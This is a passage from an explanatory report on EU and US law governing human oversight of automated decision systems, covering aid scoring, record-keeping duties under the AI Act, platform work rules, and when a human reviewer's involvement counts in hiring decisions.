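| Check a random 70 refusals | 1 | 70 | About 7 of 12 |
| Check every refusal and 20 grants | 2 | 140 | 12 of 12 |
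| Check everything | 6 | 400 | 12 of 12 |

Checking everything costs the most money, but it still requires fewer staff than working without the software. If a caseworker needs 20 minutes per application without the software, the office would need 19 people on duty, so using six overseers saves about two-thirds of that work. If the business case for the software assumed a single overseer, the city budgeted for much less oversight than its procedures describe.

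Glancing at every decision is the cheapest option and the most misleading, because the file will show that a person approved each one. A caseworker can spot some errors in a minute, such as a missing payslip. To find others, the caseworker must compare records or telephone the applicant, and 63 seconds is too short for either.

If the overseer checks only 70 randomly chosen refusals a day, about five wrong ones will still get through daily, or some 1,250 a year, even if she catches every error in the files she opens. The families wrongly refused will have to appeal, and some won't. A refusal that nobody examined may also count as a solely automated decision.

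With two overseers, the office can check every refusal and 20 grants a day. This looks like the best trade-off, but it leaves 260 grants a day unchecked. Some will be mistakes, and a family that has to repay a year of aid suffers too. The office should choose at least some of the 20 grants at random, because checking only those with the lowest confidence scores would miss mistakes the system makes with high confidence. AESIA's general advice is that the less people can oversee a system, the more demanding its other verification and governance should be. For the 260 unchecked grants, that might mean a monthly audit and a lenient policy on reclaiming money paid by mistake.

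The office could also keep one overseer, insist on six minutes per file and let the rest wait. The queue would grow by 330 files a day, or 6,600 in a month of 20 working days. Each decision would be good, but people with no other income can't wait that long.

### What overseers say they lack

Few studies ask overseers about the work itself. Faas and colleagues ran four workshops in which small groups of people with a background in psychology or computer science oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. The participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. They were told that university rules required a human to check the grades.

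Many graders tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better when they could use their judgment, for example by concentrating on borderline grades or on the kinds of answers the AI tended to mark too generously. Some preferred to check tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. That would be a bad way to choose files in a welfare office, since the difficult ones probably contain more of the mistakes.

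The participants named four needs: to know exactly what their role and responsibilities were, to understand what the AI could do and how it reached its grades, to contribute something meaningful to the grading, and to exchange views with other overseers and with the AI. Article 26 addresses the first two at least in part, through training and the instructions for use. It does not require a deployer to make the job meaningful or to let overseers exchange views, though a weekly meeting about doubtful files would take little time and might also reveal patterns that no single caseworker can see.

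The study's sessions were short, and nobody's job or benefits depended on the result. The study is good evidence of what people find frustrating about checking a machine's work, but weaker evidence of what a caseworker would need after two years of doing it. It also does not show that satisfied overseers catch more errors.

### The stronger rule for platform companies

EU law goes further for companies that organise work through an app, such as Uber and Deliveroo, which often use software to assign tasks, monitor workers and suspend accounts. These companies are covered by *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, and Article 10 deals with human oversight of these systems.

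Like the AI Act, the directive requires overseers to have competence, training and authority, but it specifies that this includes the authority to override automated decisions. Platforms must provide enough staff for effective oversight, whereas the AI Act mentions only "support". Overseers are also protected from dismissal, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment for doing their job. A platform's manager who disciplined an overseer for overriding too many suspensions would therefore break a specific rule, whereas the welfare office's manager might not. Articles 22 and 23 of the directive separately protect the people who work through the platform from adverse treatment and dismissal.

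Article 10 also requires platforms to evaluate the effects of automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination or a breach of workers' rights, the platform must take steps to prevent more such decisions, which can include changing or abandoning the system. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*).

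The directive leaves some of the same problems unsolved. It does not specify how many staff are enough, and a manager who wants to punish an overseer for overriding the system can cite slow work instead. Still, an overseer with explicit legal protection is in a better position than one who must argue that "authority" implies it.

A directive generally needs national legislation before people can rely on it against a private company, whereas the AI Act is a regulation and applies directly. Governments had until 2 December 2026 to pass that legislation. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, reported the next day that only four of the 27 member states had done so. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, identified them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of the directive into law,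 and about ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. On the eve of the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments for such delays, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for being late with the whistleblower directive. But a fine does not help a platform's overseer in Berlin who gets a warning for restoring a courier's account. Until Germany legislates, the overseer's protection depends on existing employment law, much like the caseworker's.

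## What information must follow the system from design to retirement?

Caseworkers need to know how the system behaves to question a score, and the company can't correct the system without learning what went wrong in the welfare office. The AI Act therefore requires records that pass between the company, the city and the authorities. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current wording of these duties. They apply to a newly released aid-scoring system from 2 December 2027.

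### The records at each stage

| Stage | Record | Author | Main reader | Decision it supports | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and testing | Technical documentation (Article 11, Annex IV) | Company | Market surveillance authority | Does the system meet the Act's requirements? | 10 years from release |
| Release | Instructions for use (Article 13) | Company | City and its caseworkers | When should staff rely on a score? | 10 years, as part of the technical documentation |
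| Release | Entry in the EU database (Articles 49 and 71) | Company; the city for its own use | Public and authorities | May the city use the system? Should anyone ask questions about it? | No period set |
| Use | Automatic logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26(6)) | The system | City, company and authorities | What happened, and was the system working properly? | At least 6 months |
| Use | Monitoring plan and results (Article 72) | Company, using the city's data | Company and authority | Does the system need correcting or withdrawing? | Plan: 10 years; results: no separate period |
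| Use | Serious incident report (Article 73) | Company | Market surveillance authority | Must the authority step in? | No period set |
| Modification | New conformity assessment and declaration (Articles 43 and 47) | Company, or the city if it has become the provider | Market surveillance authority | May the changed system go into use? | 10 years from release |
| Retirement | Archived logs and documents, updated database entry | Company and city | Authorities, courts and applicants' lawyers | Were past decisions sound? | Whatever remains of the periods above |

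The technical documentation is the fullest of these records. Annex IV requires it to cover, among other things, the system's purpose, design choices, training data, test results and oversight measures. The company must complete it before release and keep it up to date, though smaller companies can use a simplified form. Providers of aid-scoring systems carry out their own conformity assessment, without an independent body, so the file stays with the company unless an authority asks for it, and nobody outside the company may ever read it.

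The logs must help people identify risks, detect substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, including who verified each match. For aid scoring, the company has to work out which events are relevant. A useful entry would give the time, the model version, the records the system used, the score and the caseworker's decision. Without the model version, nobody could later tell whether a refusal in March came from the old model or the retrained one.

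The minimum period for keeping logs is six months. The period must also suit the system's purpose, and other EU or national law can change it. If the city refuses an applicant in January and deletes its logs after six months, the record of that score will be gone when a court hears the appeal in September. The city should presumably keep logs of aid decisions for at least as long as an appeal can last, but the Act does not state this explicitly. Data protection law also limits how long the city can keep personal data, so the city needs a reason for the period it chooses.

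The company and the city must each keep the logs they control. If the software runs on the company's servers, the city may hold no logs. The city's contract should then guarantee it access to the company's logs, including after the contract ends.

Under Article 72, the company must actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The 2024 Act told the Commission to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan by February 2026. The amendment replaced this with guidance and a template due by 2 September 2027, only three months before the duties begin.

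The company must report a serious incident immediately after establishing that the system caused it, or that this is reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The company may submit an incomplete first report if it needs more time to investigate. When an incident involves fundamental rights, the market surveillance authority must inform the public bodies that protect those rights.

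The report goes to a different authority if the company also developed the general-purpose model on which its scoring system runs. The amendment put most such systems under the Commission's AI Office, which receives the report and passes it to the authority in the provider's country. If the provider is in Ireland and the wrongly refused families live in Spain, the AI Office passes the report to the Irish authority, not the Spanish one.

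### What useful instructions contain

If the instructions gave only the overall accuracy of 91.5% from the earlier example, readers would not see how badly the system does on self-employed applicants. The table below breaks down the same invented test results by type of applicant, age of the tax record and type of error. Half of the 10,000 test applicants in each row were eligible for aid.

| Applicants | Files tested | Eligible people scored as ineligible | Ineligible people scored as eligible |
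|---|---|---|---|
| Employees, current tax record | 8,000 | 3% | 4% |
| Employees, tax record over a year old | 1,000 | 20% | 14% |
| Self-employed, current tax record | 500 | 40% | 20% |
| Self-employed, tax record over a year old | 500 | 70% | 30% |

For self-employed people with old tax records, the system is right half the time. They make up 5% of the files but 35% of the eligible people whom the system scores as ineligible (175 of 495). The city can therefore send their files to a caseworker without a score. It can also see that an old tax record is a warning sign for employees, which error rates by group alone would not have shown.

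The two types of error also need separate figures, because they harm different people. A system could reach 91.5% accuracy by wrongly refusing many families and rarely overpaying anyone, or the reverse. The reliability of an error rate also depends on the number of files tested. An error rate of 70% among 250 eligible people is reliable to within about six percentage points, while the same rate among ten people could easily be due to chance.

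Article 13 requires the instructions to state the system's accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it, so the company would have to warn about old tax records. The instructions must give performance for specific groups only "when appropriate". Annex IV requires the technical documentation to give the degree of accuracy for the groups on which the company intends the system to be used, without that qualification. The authority is therefore entitled to figures that the caseworker might not get. For aid scoring, leaving these figures out of the instructions seems hard to justify, because the caseworker has to decide whether to trust a score.

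The instructions must also describe the oversight measures, how to collect and read the logs, any changes the company planned in advance, the maintenance the system needs and its expected lifetime. They must be both concise and complete. A short page containing the table above for caseworkers, and a longer annex for the city's technical staff, would probably achieve this better than one long manual.

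### When the company updates the model

If the company substantially modifies the model after the city reports the low scores of self-employed applicants, it must carry out a new conformity assessment. Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies its intended purpose.

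Retraining the model every three months would not count if the company had planned it from the start and the results stayed within the limits it had set. Adding applicants' bank transactions as a new input probably would, because the company had not planned it and it could affect accuracy and discrimination. Correcting a spelling mistake on the screen would not count, even though it is unplanned, because it changes neither compliance nor purpose.

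For systems that keep learning after release, Article 43 exempts changes to the system and its performance from a new assessment only if the provider determined them beforehand and recorded them in the technical documentation. Writing "we will retrain the model as needed" in the first assessment should not be enough to avoid later ones, because it does not specify any level of performance.

The company needs a new assessment even if the city is the only customer and just continues to use the modified system. The update also makes other records outdated. If errors for self-employed people fall from 40% to 15% but errors for recent immigrants rise, caseworkers who still have the old table will misjudge which scores to distrust. The city should get the new instructions before the new model starts scoring applications, and it may need to revise its fundamental rights impact assessment.

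A quick fix can also destroy evidence. After a serious incident, the company must inform the authorities before it investigates in any way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. If the model is wrongly refusing families, the safest course is to suspend it, save a copy of the model and its logs, tell the authorities, and then repair it.

### When the city becomes the provider

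Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. The last is the easiest to do by accident. Suppose the city licenses a general-purpose chatbot to draft letters, and a manager then tells caseworkers to use it to recommend who should get aid. The city has created an eligibility system and is now responsible for its technical documentation, conformity assessment, monitoring and registration.

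According to the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, the chatbot's supplier would normally have to help, including by providing sufficient technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving access for testing. But the supplier owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the city responsible for documenting a model it cannot inspect. Complying with the duties created by the manager's instruction could take the city months.

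The city's position is less clear if it uses the aid-scoring system's eligibility scores to select families for fraud investigations. That system is already high-risk, so the rule on systems that become high-risk does not apply. The city might have made a substantial modification, since the definition of that term covers changes of intended purpose. But the definition also requires "a change to an AI system", and the city has not altered the software. If that phrase requires a change to the software, the city remains a deployer that has breached its duty to follow the instructions. If a new purpose is enough, the city has become a provider. The second reading gives families more protection, because someone would have to test whether the score predicts fraud before the city used it that way.

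### When the city switches the system off

The Act has no separate article on retirement, and its retention periods do not start when a system is retired. The ten-year period for technical documentation starts when the system goes on the market or into service. If the company releases the system in January 2028 and the city uses it until June 2039, the company's duty to keep the original documentation would end in January 2038, more than a year before the last family received a score. A substantial modification would presumably start a new period for the modified version.

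The logs of the last decisions could disappear in December 2039 if the city kept them for only six months. Before switching the system off, the city should compare that date with the time limits for appeals, for reopening old decisions and for reclaiming overpaid aid. It should also export the logs in a format that people can read without the company's software.

Article 18 requires the company to keep documents but does not expressly require it to keep a working copy of the model. Without that copy, an expert could read how the system was supposed to work but could not rerun a disputed application. The city can require the company by contract to preserve each version of the model. National law must set conditions for keeping the documentation available to authorities if the company goes bankrupt, but this does not cover the model or the city's access to it.

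### What makers of general-purpose models must pass on

The aid-scoring company may use another company's language model to read scanned payslips and letters. Article 53 requires makers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on those models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act. The rule has applied to new models since August 2025.

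Annex XII requires the model maker to describe at least the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses, how to integrate it, the formats and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of its training data. Some of these details can affect a family's aid. For example, if the model can process only 20 pages at a time, the software might ignore childcare costs listed on page 21 of an application.

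The annex does not expressly require test results, and the model maker could not know how well its model reads the payslips of self-employed people in a particular city, so the aid-scoring company has to test that itself. Makers of free and open-source models are exempt from this duty if they publish the model's parameters and information on its architecture and use, unless the model poses systemic risk. The duty is also subject to protection for trade secrets.

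An unannounced update to the language model could change the scores even if the aid-scoring company hasn't changed its own software. Article 53 requires the model maker to keep its information up to date but sets no notice period. Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the aid-scoring company needs. The agreement should guarantee advance notice of updates and, ideally, access to the old version until the company has tested the new one.

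Model makers vary widely in how much they disclose publicly. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave major developers an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used for training, and the use and effects of their models. The fall partly reflects new companies and new questions in the index, so it does not prove that every developer became more secretive. The index also measures only what companies publish, whereas Article 53 lets them give much of the required information privately to their customers. A low score therefore shows that outsiders can check little, but it is not evidence of a breach.

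### How much the public can see

Most of these records for the aid-scoring system never reach the public. The technical documentation, logs, monitoring results and incident reports go to the company, the city or the authorities, and the authorities must keep what they receive confidential. Article 73 does not require anyone to publish an incident report or tell the affected families about it.

The main exception is the EU database, which must be publicly accessible, easy to navigate and machine-readable. Under Annex VIII of the 2024 Act, the company's entry includes the system's purpose, a short description of its data and logic, and the instructions for use. The city's entry includes a summary of its fundamental rights impact assessment. A local journalist could therefore learn that the city scores aid applications and, if the instructions are good, that the scores are unreliable for self-employed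 people. Companies that decide their system is exempt from the high-risk duties must also register it. The Commission proposed dropping that requirement, but lawmakers kept it.

However, publishing the instructions may make them less informative. Competitors and reporters can then see any error rates a company gives caseworkers, and the company can use the words "when appropriate" as an excuse to leave some out. Authorities can counter this by comparing the published instructions with the error rates for different groups in the technical documentation.

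The database also has large gaps. Private companies do not have to register their use of a system, so a rejected job applicant can look up a hiring system but not the employers that use it. Systems for policing, migration and border control go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. Systems for critical infrastructure are registered nationally instead.

Publishing everything would expose details of people's incomes and families contained in the logs of aid applications, and few members of the public could make use of the full technical file. Confidential records can still protect applicants if a competent authority reads them. But because the company assesses its own system, nobody independent has to check the file before the system is released, so the protection depends on authorities having the staff and the inclination to ask for it. The public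 would gain most from mandatory error rates by group in the instructions and anonymised summaries of serious incidents, neither of which need expose anyone's personal data.

### The draft standards on logging and transparency

The Act does not specify what a log entry should contain or how detailed the instructions should be. European and international standards bodies are working on both questions, but providers cannot yet rely on that work for a presumption of compliance.

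The draft European logging standard, prEN 18229-1, went to DIN and the other national members of CEN and CENELEC for comment on 28 May 2026. It would require the provider to choose a level of traceability that suits the system's purpose and risks. If a possible harm is irreversible, the logs would have to last until people can identify and attribute the harm. If a family loses its home after a wrongful refusal, that could take far more than six months.

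For the purposes of Article 12, the draft defines traceability as being able to reconstruct enough of how the system was functioning for an authority or provider to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This is narrower than explaining why one applicant was refused. A log could show that the approved model ran correctly without showing why it gave that applicant a score of 43.

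The draft also relies on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, for part of its content. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) says that the international standard supplies the technical foundation and the European one connects it to the Act. An earlier draft, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), groups the events that trigger a log entry into operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. These events include software errors, unusual inputs, signs of bias and model drift (a gradual change in performance). The earlier draft also warns that developers cannot fully know what is worth logging until a system is running, and that logging costs money and can slow the system down. The aid-scoring company therefore has reason to review which events it logs after the first few months of use.

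ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage by June 2026, according to Smith. The transparency standard, prEN 18229-2, covers terminology, requirements and guidance, mainly for providers. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed it and both logging standards as under development in July. It lists the quality management standard as published, although the draft had not received enough support in January. A setback at the enquiry stage therefore need not delay a standard for years.

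CEN and CENELEC have also shortened the process. Under an exceptional measure announced in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), an AI standard approved at the enquiry stage can skip the usual formal vote. Skipping the vote removes a last chance for national members to reject the text. Outsiders already have trouble following the work, and in November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called on the Commission to address this.

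The European logging standard is due for publication on 30 May 2027, six months before the duties begin for aid scoring. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will review the standard after publication, and citation in the Official Journal will follow that review. A company that waits for the citation before designing its logs could have little time to build and test them.

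## When does a human's part in a decision count in law?

Some laws protect people only from decisions made without meaningful human involvement. An organisation may therefore avoid legal duties by adding a reviewer who changes no outcomes, unless courts and regulators examine what the reviewer does. Other laws apply even when a person checks the output carefully.

Hiring is a useful test case because all the laws compared here cover it. Suppose a retailer buys a tool that reads CVs and gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100. A thousand people apply, and the tool recommends rejecting the 600 who score below 60. A recruiter has two hours to confirm those rejections, or 12 seconds for each. Her screen shows a name, a score and two buttons, and she has to open a separate window to see the CV. She is free to change any result. She opens 15 CVs, reinstates three of those applicants and confirms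 the other 597 rejections.

### Article 22 and the token reviewer

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Recital 71 cites online recruitment without human intervention as an example. The EU's Court of Justice treats the article as a prohibition, so it applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

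An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on the contract or consent condition, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities revised in February 2018 and the EDPB later endorsed, a decision can count as "solely" automated even if a person took part in it. Otherwise, a single click by a reviewer would remove the protection. A token gesture is therefore not enough. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

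The retailer's recruiter has the authority and may well have the competence. But she considered only a score for 585 of the applicants, so their rejections very probably count as solely automated. Reviewing a file only after an applicant complains doesn't change this, because the rejection has already taken effect. That later review is one of the safeguards for an automated decision.

The guidelines do not set a minimum number of overrides. The recruiter changed only 0.5% of the recommendations but disagreed with three of the 15 she examined. If she had opened the remaining files and disagreed at the same rate, she would have reinstated another 117 people. The true figure could be much lower if the 15 CVs she opened were the ones that looked most doubtful.

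### SCHUFA and the score that decides

A reviewer at one company may rely on a score produced by another. The Court of Justice ruled on such a case, C-634/21, in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay loans and sells the scores to banks. A bank refused a loan to an applicant (OQ in the judgment) after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and delete entries that OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

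The court set out three conditions for Article 22: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA's calculation was automated profiling, which met the second condition. For the third, the court relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The score therefore affected the applicant significantly, even though it was the bank that formally refused the loan.

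The judges also reasoned that, on SCHUFA's reading, the agency would not have to provide information about an automated decision because it had not made one. The bank might have to provide it but would not know how the agency had calculated the score. To close this gap, the court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. It left the German court to determine whether German law validly authorised the practice.

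The ruling could also apply to a company that scores CVs for employers, since an employment contract is a contract too. Hamburg's data protection commissioner took this view on the day of the judgment, giving AI tools that pre-sort job applications as an example. But the court did not define "draws strongly". A bank that refuses almost everyone with a low score clearly draws strongly on it, but an employer that interviews a third of its low scorers is a harder case. The ruling also matters less when the retailer runs the tool itself, since the retailer is then responsible for both the score and the rejection.

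### Uber and the missing evidence of review

In April 2023, eight months before SCHUFA, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered a case in which the human reviewers worked for the company that ran the software. Uber had deactivated the accounts of several drivers after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. Uber said that its risk team in Kraków investigated such cases and that two employees had to agree before it removed a driver permanently. A lower court had accepted this explanation in 2021.

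The appeal court found that Uber had failed to show that its employees' involvement was much more than symbolic. Uber had sent the drivers standardised messages, had not spoken to them before deactivating their accounts, and had provided no information about the reviewers' qualifications or knowledge. Drivers who lost access to the app lost income, so the effect was significant, and Article 22 applied.

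The case shows that adding a second reviewer does not fix a superficial check, and that evidence of the review matters. The drivers could not observe what happened in Kraków, while Uber could have produced work records, training materials or notes on individual cases. The retailer would face the same difficulty, since a policy stating that "a recruiter reviews every rejection" would not help much if its software recorded 600 confirmations in two hours and only 15 opened CVs.

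The court based its judgment on what Uber had failed to prove, so the judgment does not establish how much review is enough. A company that uses standard letters and never hears the person's side needs other evidence that someone considered the case, but it does not necessarily have to telephone everyone before deciding.

### The proposal to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package on data law, separate from the AI Act amendment that took effect in July 2026. The new text would list when solely automated decisions are allowed instead of stating a right not to be subject to them. It would also let an organisation treat such a decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. A bank could then rely on the contract exception without first showing that using loan officers instead was unworkable.

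EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal moved the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Industry supporters saw it as a useful clarification, because automating a decision can be necessary even if a person could make it. The proposal would not have defined meaningful human involvement, so the hurried recruiter's legal position would have remained unclear.

Member states appear to have moved away from the change. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text in the Council, which represents national governments, dropped it. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes the Council's positions on personal data, AI training and cookies, but mentions no change to Article 22. Negotiations between the institutions can begin once Parliament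 has adopted its own position, which was expected in February 2027 according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Until the institutions agree on a different text, the existing article and the case law on it apply.

### Britain and California define meaningful involvement

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. When assessing this, an organisation must consider, among other things, the extent to which it used profiling to reach the decision. The CV tool profiles applicants by predicting their suitability, so this factor counts against the retailer.

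Parliament used the word "meaningful" in the statute but did not define it. Existing guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, requires reviewers to weigh and interpret a recommendation, be able to go against it, and consider the available data. The 12-second check would probably fail that test. But the Act also lets ministers specify by regulation when human involvement does or does not count as meaningful, so they could clarify the test or make it easier to pass for a whole category of decisions.

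A British employer whose human review is only nominal faces milder consequences than one in the EU. Unless the decision relies on sensitive data, such as health records, the employer no longer generally needs one of the three exceptions. It must instead tell applicants about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. An employer that relies on a nominal reviewer is therefore more likely to breach these safeguards than a general ban on automated decisions.

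California gives the most explicit definition. Its privacy regulator's rules on automated decision-making technology cover tools that replace or substantially replace human decision-making in areas such as hiring, housing and lending. Businesses already using such tools must comply by 1 January 2027. To avoid the rules, a business needs a reviewer who meets three conditions:

- The reviewer knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
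- The reviewer analyses the output and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision.
- The reviewer has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The recruiter fails the second condition for every unopened CV. The retailer must therefore notify applicants before using the tool, answer requests for information about it and, subject to exceptions, let them opt out.

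An earlier draft covered tools that substantially facilitated a human decision, for example by supplying a key factor. The regulator removed that language in 2025, so even an influential score can now fall outside the rules if a recruiter reviews it carefully. However, California's civil rights rules on employment, in force since October 2025, would still apply to the retailer because they cover systems that merely facilitate a human decision. Under those rules, careful review would not exempt the retailer from liability if the tool discriminated.

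### Colorado and New York measure influence

Colorado adopted a broad AI law in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers automated technology that materially influences important decisions about people, including employment decisions. An output can have that influence by ranking or scoring people, even if a person makes the final choice. The law therefore covers the CV tool even if the recruiter reads every CV, unless the score has no more than a trivial effect on the result.

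Colorado's law lets people seek human review after an adverse decision, to the extent commercially reasonable. Human review in Colorado is therefore mainly a remedy, whereas in California, human review before the decision can remove the duties altogether.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, also depends on how much a tool influences the decision, but it sets a higher threshold. It covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion in hiring or promotion. The city's rules limit that phrase to cases where the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions based on other factors, including a person's judgment.

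The law applies if an employer gives the score a weight of 40%, an interview 30% and experience 30%. It does not apply if all three count equally, even though the score may still decide who gets the job. The hurried recruiter's tool falls within the law because the score was the only factor in most rejections. If she had read every CV and given it as much weight as the score, the retailer could probably have avoided the duties.

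Those duties are an annual bias audit by an independent auditor, a public summary of its results, and a notice to candidates at least ten business days before the employer uses the tool.

### Why New York's missing notices are hard to interpret

Few employers seem to have published an audit report or a notice. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a jobseeker might. The students found 18 reports and 13 notices.

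These figures do not give a compliance rate, because nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 391 used a covered tool. The 18 audits would suggest that 90% of covered employers had published one if there were 20 such employers, but only 9% if there were 200. An employer can conclude that the law does not apply because its recruiters give the score no more weight than other criteria, and it need not publish that conclusion or its reasons. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", since a missing notice may mean either that an employer broke the law or that the law did not apply.

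The employer also has a motive to decide that the law does not apply to it. A published audit showing that the tool selects far fewer women than men could help a rejected applicant sue. If the city finds out that no audit was published, the employer risks a civil penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones.

The New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit of the city's enforcement suggests that the silence did conceal some breaches. The city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied largely on complaints but had received only two about these tools. Applicants who never receive a notice have little reason to suspect that there is anything to complain about.

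Still, the auditors found only potential violations, and 32 companies are too few to estimate a violation rate for the whole city. A better rule would require every employer using a scoring tool to disclose it, including those that consider themselves exempt. Researchers would then know how many employers use these tools, and regulators could check the weight employers claim to give the scores against actual hiring records.

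### The AI Act starts with purpose

The EU's AI Act avoids most of this difficulty by classifying the system before anyone uses it. Recruitment is one of the uses listed in Annex III, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk system. Under the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement does not affect whether a system falls within a listed use, because it does not change the system's purpose. Providers must enable human oversight of high-risk systems, so they cannot avoid the classification by adding an overseer.

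The exemption that covers the tool for summarising medical reports is in Article 6(3). A provider may claim it if the system meets at least one of four conditions, which might work as follows in hiring.

| Condition | Hiring task that might qualify | Similar task that would not |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Convert CVs to a common format | Rank CVs by quality |
| Improvement of completed human work | Correct the grammar in a recruiter's finished assessment | Replace the assessment with a different one |
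| Detection of patterns in past decisions | Flag inconsistent decisions for proper human review | Change those decisions automatically |
| Preparation for an assessment | Find the relevant passage of the hiring policy | Recommend whom to reject |

The draft interprets these conditions narrowly. A score or ranking involves a value judgment, so producing one is not a narrow procedural task. A recommendation about a specific case is not preparatory, even if a person must consider it before deciding. When a system detects patterns, human review must be meaningful and cover the elements of the original assessment, so a quick confirmation would not be enough.

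A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their likely performance at work, which is what the CV tool does. The European Commission applies the same rule to a tool that checks recruiters' past decisions for deviations, which loses the exemption if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

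A provider also cannot avoid the rules by splitting the tool into modules. If one module extracts qualifications, another compares them with the job description and a third produces a shortlist, the draft treats them as a single system. If a company advertises its chatbot as good at choosing candidates, it cannot escape classification by prohibiting recruitment in its terms of service.

The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies, which creates some of the same temptation to avoid the rules as in New York. But the AI Act requires the provider to document its reasons before release and register the exempt system. Outsiders can therefore discover that a provider has claimed an exemption, which they cannot do under New York's law. Market surveillance authorities can also reclassify the system and penalise a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

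The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, though providers had expected it by 2 February. The consultation stayed open until 23 July, and the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page still describes the text as a draft awaiting formal adoption. There is no formal timetable, according to *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte. Even the final guidelines will not bind courts, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow them.

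### One recruiter under every test

The table shows how each test applies to the retailer's CV tool, assuming the employer is within the law's territorial and size limits. The last column covers the case where the recruiter instead studies every CV, understands the score's weaknesses and gives the score no more weight than other criteria.

| Test | What matters | Hurried recruiter | Careful recruiter |
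|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Authority, competence and attention to all relevant data | Very probably a solely automated decision, prohibited without an exception | Outside Article 22 |
| SCHUFA | Whether the employer draws strongly on another company's score | The score itself is probably an automated decision | Probably not an automated decision |
| Uber | Evidence that review was more than symbolic | The retailer would struggle to prove it | Outside Article 22 if records support the account |
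| UK, Data (Use and Access) Act | Meaningful involvement, considering the extent of profiling | Safeguards probably apply | Safeguards for automated decisions do not apply |
| California privacy rules, from January 2027 | Understanding, analysis and authority | Covered | Not covered |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Material influence on the decision | Covered | Probably still covered |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Whether the score is the sole or dominant factor, or overrules others | Covered | Probably not covered |
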